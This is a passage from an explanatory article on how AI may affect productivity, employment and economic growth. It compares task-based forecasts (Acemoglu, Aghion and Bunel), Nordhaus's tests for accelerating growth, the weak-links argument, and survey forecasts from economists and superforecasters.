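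Output has risen while hours worked have stayed nearly flat, so American businesses as a whole are not producing the same amount with fewer people. These figures don't show whether faster productivity growth led to more output or to fewer hours worked, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The table compares the actual figures since late 2019 with two hypothetical cases in which productivity kept growing at 1.5% a year.

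| Case | Output | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | +20% | +3% |
| Slower productivity growth, same hours | +14% | +3% |
| Slower productivity growth, same output | +20% | +8% |

If a shortage of workers would have held businesses back, the second row is the right comparison, and all of the faster productivity growth went into raising output. If businesses could have hired freely but had a limited number of customers, the third row is the right comparison, and all of the faster growth went into replacing labor. In either case, AI accounts for the difference only to the extent that it contributed to the faster productivity growth.

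Matthew Martin, an economist at Oxford Economics, told Marketplace that the labor force is growing slowly, which limits how many people businesses can hire. Unemployment was 4.1% in July and had stayed close to that level since late 2024, so the share of the labor force without work has not been growing. But real pay has barely risen. If workers were simply scarce, employers should be competing for them with higher pay, as they did in the 1920s. Li concludes that the supply of workers and the demand for them have slowed together.

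National hours can also stay flat while AI replaces workers in some industries and other industries hire them. Ma reports that Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics found that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown thinks earlier job cuts in these industries corrected for overhiring during the pandemic, but that continuing cuts during a boom are a sign of AI.

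## What does each pattern imply for forecasts of growth?

If AI mostly replaces workers but saves little money, or helps some firms take customers from others, it will add very little to economic growth. Large savings or expansion across whole industries could raise annual growth by several tenths of a percentage point, perhaps more than a full point, for about a decade. For growth to stay higher after that, AI would have to keep speeding up research. Most economists forecast only a small increase. They disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

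### From task studies to a growth forecast

Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the cost share of the affected tasks by the average saving. He estimates that over ten years AI will affect about 4.6% of tasks and make them about 14.4% cheaper:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP therefore rises by about 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different values into the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. The table breaks down both forecasts.

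| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years (product of the above) | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The share of tasks explains more of the gap than any other input, but not all of it. The 60% figure comes from research that rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve, and Aghion and Bunel assume that it also holds as a share of GDP. With the lowest and highest values they found for each input, the formula gives a range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

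The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies and gets an intermediate result. According to Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, the forecast assumes that AI could soon affect about 10% of GDP, with labor savings of 25% that may grow to 40%. It projects that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

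TFP gains usually lead to more investment, which raises output further. If capital earns 30% of income and grows as fast as output, output per hour eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by 0.7. Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66% would then raise output per hour by about 0.9%, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% would raise it by almost 10%.

### Which inputs are out of date?

Most of these numbers come from 2023 or describe the technology of that time. The 19.9% is a rating of what language models could do in 2023. American employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues already used AI for about 4.5% of a 40-hour week, close to the share of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect after ten years. The comparison is rough because some of that use may save no money.

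The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, such as cameras that inspect products, and is based on costs at the time. Aghion and Bunel use 50%, which is based on computing costs falling by 22% a year. If they fall by 50% a year, the computer vision study implies that using AI would pay in about 80% of the tasks. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates suggest that the quality-adjusted price of AI has recently fallen faster than 50% a year. Changing only this input to 80% raises Acemoglu's forecast to 2.3% over the decade and Aghion and Bunel's to about 1.1 points a year. However, 80% may be too high, because the cost of checking AI's work and reorganizing around it probably falls more slowly than the price of computing.

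The estimates of labor savings come from experiments on writing, customer support and programming with tools from 2023 or earlier. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog analysis, compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's and finds that the entire difference between their forecasts comes from the time saved per task. Newer tools save more time, but a forecaster should not simply insert today's speedups into the formula, because the formula uses the saving on the finished product. On GitHub, for example, AI tools raised software releases far less than code changes.

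### What each pattern implies

The table shows what a forecaster should expect if one pattern came to dominate the economy.

| Pattern | Output | Employment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with small savings | Almost flat | Falls at adopters, and in total unless others hire the workers | Falls |
| Replacement with large savings, and workers find new jobs | Grows faster for about a decade | Dips, then recovers | Falls unless new tasks appear |
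| Expansion at adopters and across their industries | Grows faster while AI spreads | Steady or higher | Steady, or lower if AI takes over tasks |
| Expansion at adopters only, at rivals' expense | Almost flat | Up at adopters, down at rivals, probably down overall | Falls if adopters pay out less of their income as wages |
| No visible effect, with heavy intangible investment | Flat, then higher if the investment succeeds | May rise while firms reorganize | Looks too high at first, then falls |
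| No visible effect, with little intangible investment | No change | No change | No change |

**Replacement with small savings.** Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 5% of an economy's costs. A 5% saving on those tasks raises TFP by only 0.25% in total. If labor receives 60% of income, the output lost when just 0.4% of the workforce stays out of work would cancel that gain (0.6 × 0.4% ≈ 0.25%). The forecast should rise if adopters' cost per unit, including AI fees and the time spent checking, begins to fall faster, but not because they cut more jobs.

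**Replacement with large savings.** In the same economy, a 50% saving raises TFP by 2.5% over the decade, or 0.25 points a year. This assumes that displaced workers find equally productive jobs. If 3% of the workforce had to move to jobs half as productive, the gain in output would shrink to about 1.6%. The next step is therefore to check what displaced workers earn a year or two later, with payroll records that follow people between employers.

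Even if workers move successfully to new work, the gains may be small. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, where workers can change occupations and learn new skills, moderate AI progress raises average wages by 28%. The gain falls to 0.3% when the model includes the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers.

**Expansion across industries.** If industries that produce a fifth of GDP raise their productivity growth by 2 percentage points, they add about 0.4 points to national growth. Employment in these industries doesn't fall as long as lower prices bring in enough new customers. Forecasters should lower their employment forecasts for these industries once further price cuts barely raise sales, as happened in steel and textiles. The industries' contribution to growth will also shrink as people spend a smaller share of their income on the cheaper products.

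**Expansion at rivals' expense.** Suppose one firm in five adopts AI and sells 10% more, all of it to customers taken from the other four. Once every firm has adopted AI, there are no non-adopters left to take customers from, and the industry sells the same amount as before. A forecast that applied the first firm's 10% gain to the whole industry would be too high. If the total quantity the industry sells rises as the rivals catch up, the forecast should move toward industry-wide expansion.

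**No visible effect.** Fruits and Stout describe two interpretations of flat national data. AI's total effect may be small, or firms may still be reorganizing. The amount firms invest in reorganizing helps distinguish the two. If they spend an extra 1% of GDP a year on training and redesign for five years, they build up new assets worth about 5% of GDP. At an annual return of 10% to 25%, those assets would raise output by 0.5% to 1.25%. Without such spending, there is no hidden investment to produce a later gain, so the forecast should stay near zero until better tools or wider use raise output.

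The key evidence will be whether productivity at the firms that invested rises above that of similar firms once this spending levels off. If it doesn't, the forecast should fall. The gain could take a very long time to appear in national figures, because official statistics can understate productivity for well over a decade, according to Syverson's Economic Innovation Group paper.

Disappointing results could also hurt growth sooner, by ending the data center boom. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists most often expect the next recession to begin in 2029 or later, and consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. Such a collapse would lower GDP growth immediately, even if businesses that use AI remained just as productive.

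### A higher level of output or lasting faster growth?

Syverson calculates that if productivity grows by 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% for a decade, GDP per person ends up 7% higher. The gap stays at 7% if growth then returns to 1.5%, but reaches 41% after 50 years if growth remains at 2.2%. Data from the first decade look the same in both cases.

Aghion and Bunel expect that the gain from using AI to produce goods and services will be temporary. They also base a forecast on past booms, which temporarily raised annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during electrification and by 0.8 percentage points in the United States during the computer boom.

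*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity only until everyone had one. The dynamo had a longer effect because it prompted further inventions. The microscope helped scientists make discoveries, so its benefits could continue long after laboratories had bought one.

Even a tool for research doesn't automatically raise growth forever. The economist Charles Jones developed a model in which each advance makes the next one harder to find. In simple form,

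growth of A = R ÷ A^β

where A is TFP, R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, TFP grows at the growth rate of R divided by β. Suppose β is 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year, so TFP grows by 1%. If AI doubles research effort once, TFP growth jumps to 2% but gradually drifts back to 1%, leaving TFP about 26% higher than otherwise. If AI instead makes research effort grow by 9% a year, TFP growth rises to 3% and stays there.

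A lasting acceleration therefore requires AI's contribution to research to keep growing, for example because more computing power lets more AI systems do research at once. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, call the 0.68-point estimate a lower bound because it leaves out this possibility. The evidence so far is limited. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has sped up well-defined research tasks, but the social scientists who received Claude Code started more projects and did not clearly finish more papers. METR (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether automating AI research would transform the economy.

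### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

Growth could also accelerate if machines replaced people so completely that the economy no longer needed more workers to expand. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, examined this possibility in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The basic mechanism follows from how capital grows:

growth of capital = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

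Normally, adding machines without adding workers lowers output per unit of capital, so growth slows. If machines can do all the work, this no longer happens. Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output, each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. Capital and output then grow by 5% a year. If better technology doubles what each dollar of capital produces, they grow by 15% a year.

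Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before such an acceleration. Productivity growth should keep rising, capital should grow faster than output, and capital's share of income should move toward 100%. Computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Consumers should spend a growing share of their income on information products as these get cheaper, since otherwise the rest of the economy would hold growth back.

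Most of these signs were missing from the American data he studied. Some trends pointed toward an acceleration, but at their pace it would have been roughly a century away.

The data for 2026 are more mixed. The labor share is at a record low and investment in computing equipment is growing very fast, but productivity and TFP are not growing unusually fast. The labor share is now 52.7%, and it fell by roughly 0.9 points over the past year. At that rate, it would take almost 60 years to reach zero. If productivity growth rose for several years while the labor share fell steadily, that would be a good reason to take forecasts of much faster growth more seriously.

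### Can tasks that AI can't do hold growth back?

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the tasks AI can't do, which they call weak links, will limit growth. Suppose AI can do half of all work for free, the other half still requires people, and every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If all workers move to the human tasks, output doubles. After that, it grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks, however much AI improves.

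In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation accelerates growth, but slowly. Output is about 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060. Demirer and colleagues estimated a low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort on GitHub, which suggests that weak links already matter in software.

One reply is that output could still grow quickly on the way to its limit. If output doubled over ten years, it would grow by about 7% a year, far faster than in any past American productivity boom. Another reply is that the human share of the work may keep shrinking. In the same example, the limit is ten times today's output if AI can do 90% of the work, and there is no such limit if it can do everything. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the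 chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labor.

Some delays could remain even then. Aghion and Bunel point out that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in experiments. So the disagreement is partly about robotics and the physical world. Falling prices and faster output in construction, care and laboratory work would be stronger evidence against the weak-links argument than further gains in software.

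### What economists and superforecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for a best overall forecast and one that assumed rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, at no higher cost. The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

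| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. They expected modest growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly, but they also cited an aging population and shortages of energy and chips.

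The forecasts can also show how much expansion and replacement economists expect. In the rapid scenario, GDP in 2050 is 25% higher than in their overall forecast, and the share of adults in the labor force is 55.0% instead of 58.3%. If the adult population is the same in both cases, output per person in the labor force is about 33% higher. Expansion accounts for roughly four-fifths of that gain and replacement for roughly one-fifth.

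The uncertainty around the medians is large. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year in the late 2040s. Some people in the AI field expect even faster growth. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If TFP would otherwise grow by 1% a year, this would mean growth of about 10.5% a year.

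Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so those who did may not be typical. The forecasts are also nearly a year old. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts and superforecasters on another panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025. The experts still seem to have underestimated AI's near-term progress. They predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

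Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the typical economist's forecast of annual growth rises by only about one percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI. Evidence from businesses that use AI should therefore do more to settle the disagreement than further improvement in the models.

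### Does organizational change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to study how regulators could make testing faster.

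The speed at which organizations adapt makes a large difference to the growth forecast, even if the eventual gain is the same. A 7% rise in output adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth if organizations adapt within ten years, and just over 0.2 points if they need thirty. The slow redesign of electrified factories and today's bottlenecks in code review both support the view that the gains depend on organizational change, but neither shows how long that change will take with AI. If new firms built around AI grew quickly and older firms copied them within a few years, that would justify forecasting a shorter delay.

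Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. If agents began to produce research that experts accepted and other researchers built on, forecasters would have reason to raise their estimates of long-run growth as well as gains over the next decade.
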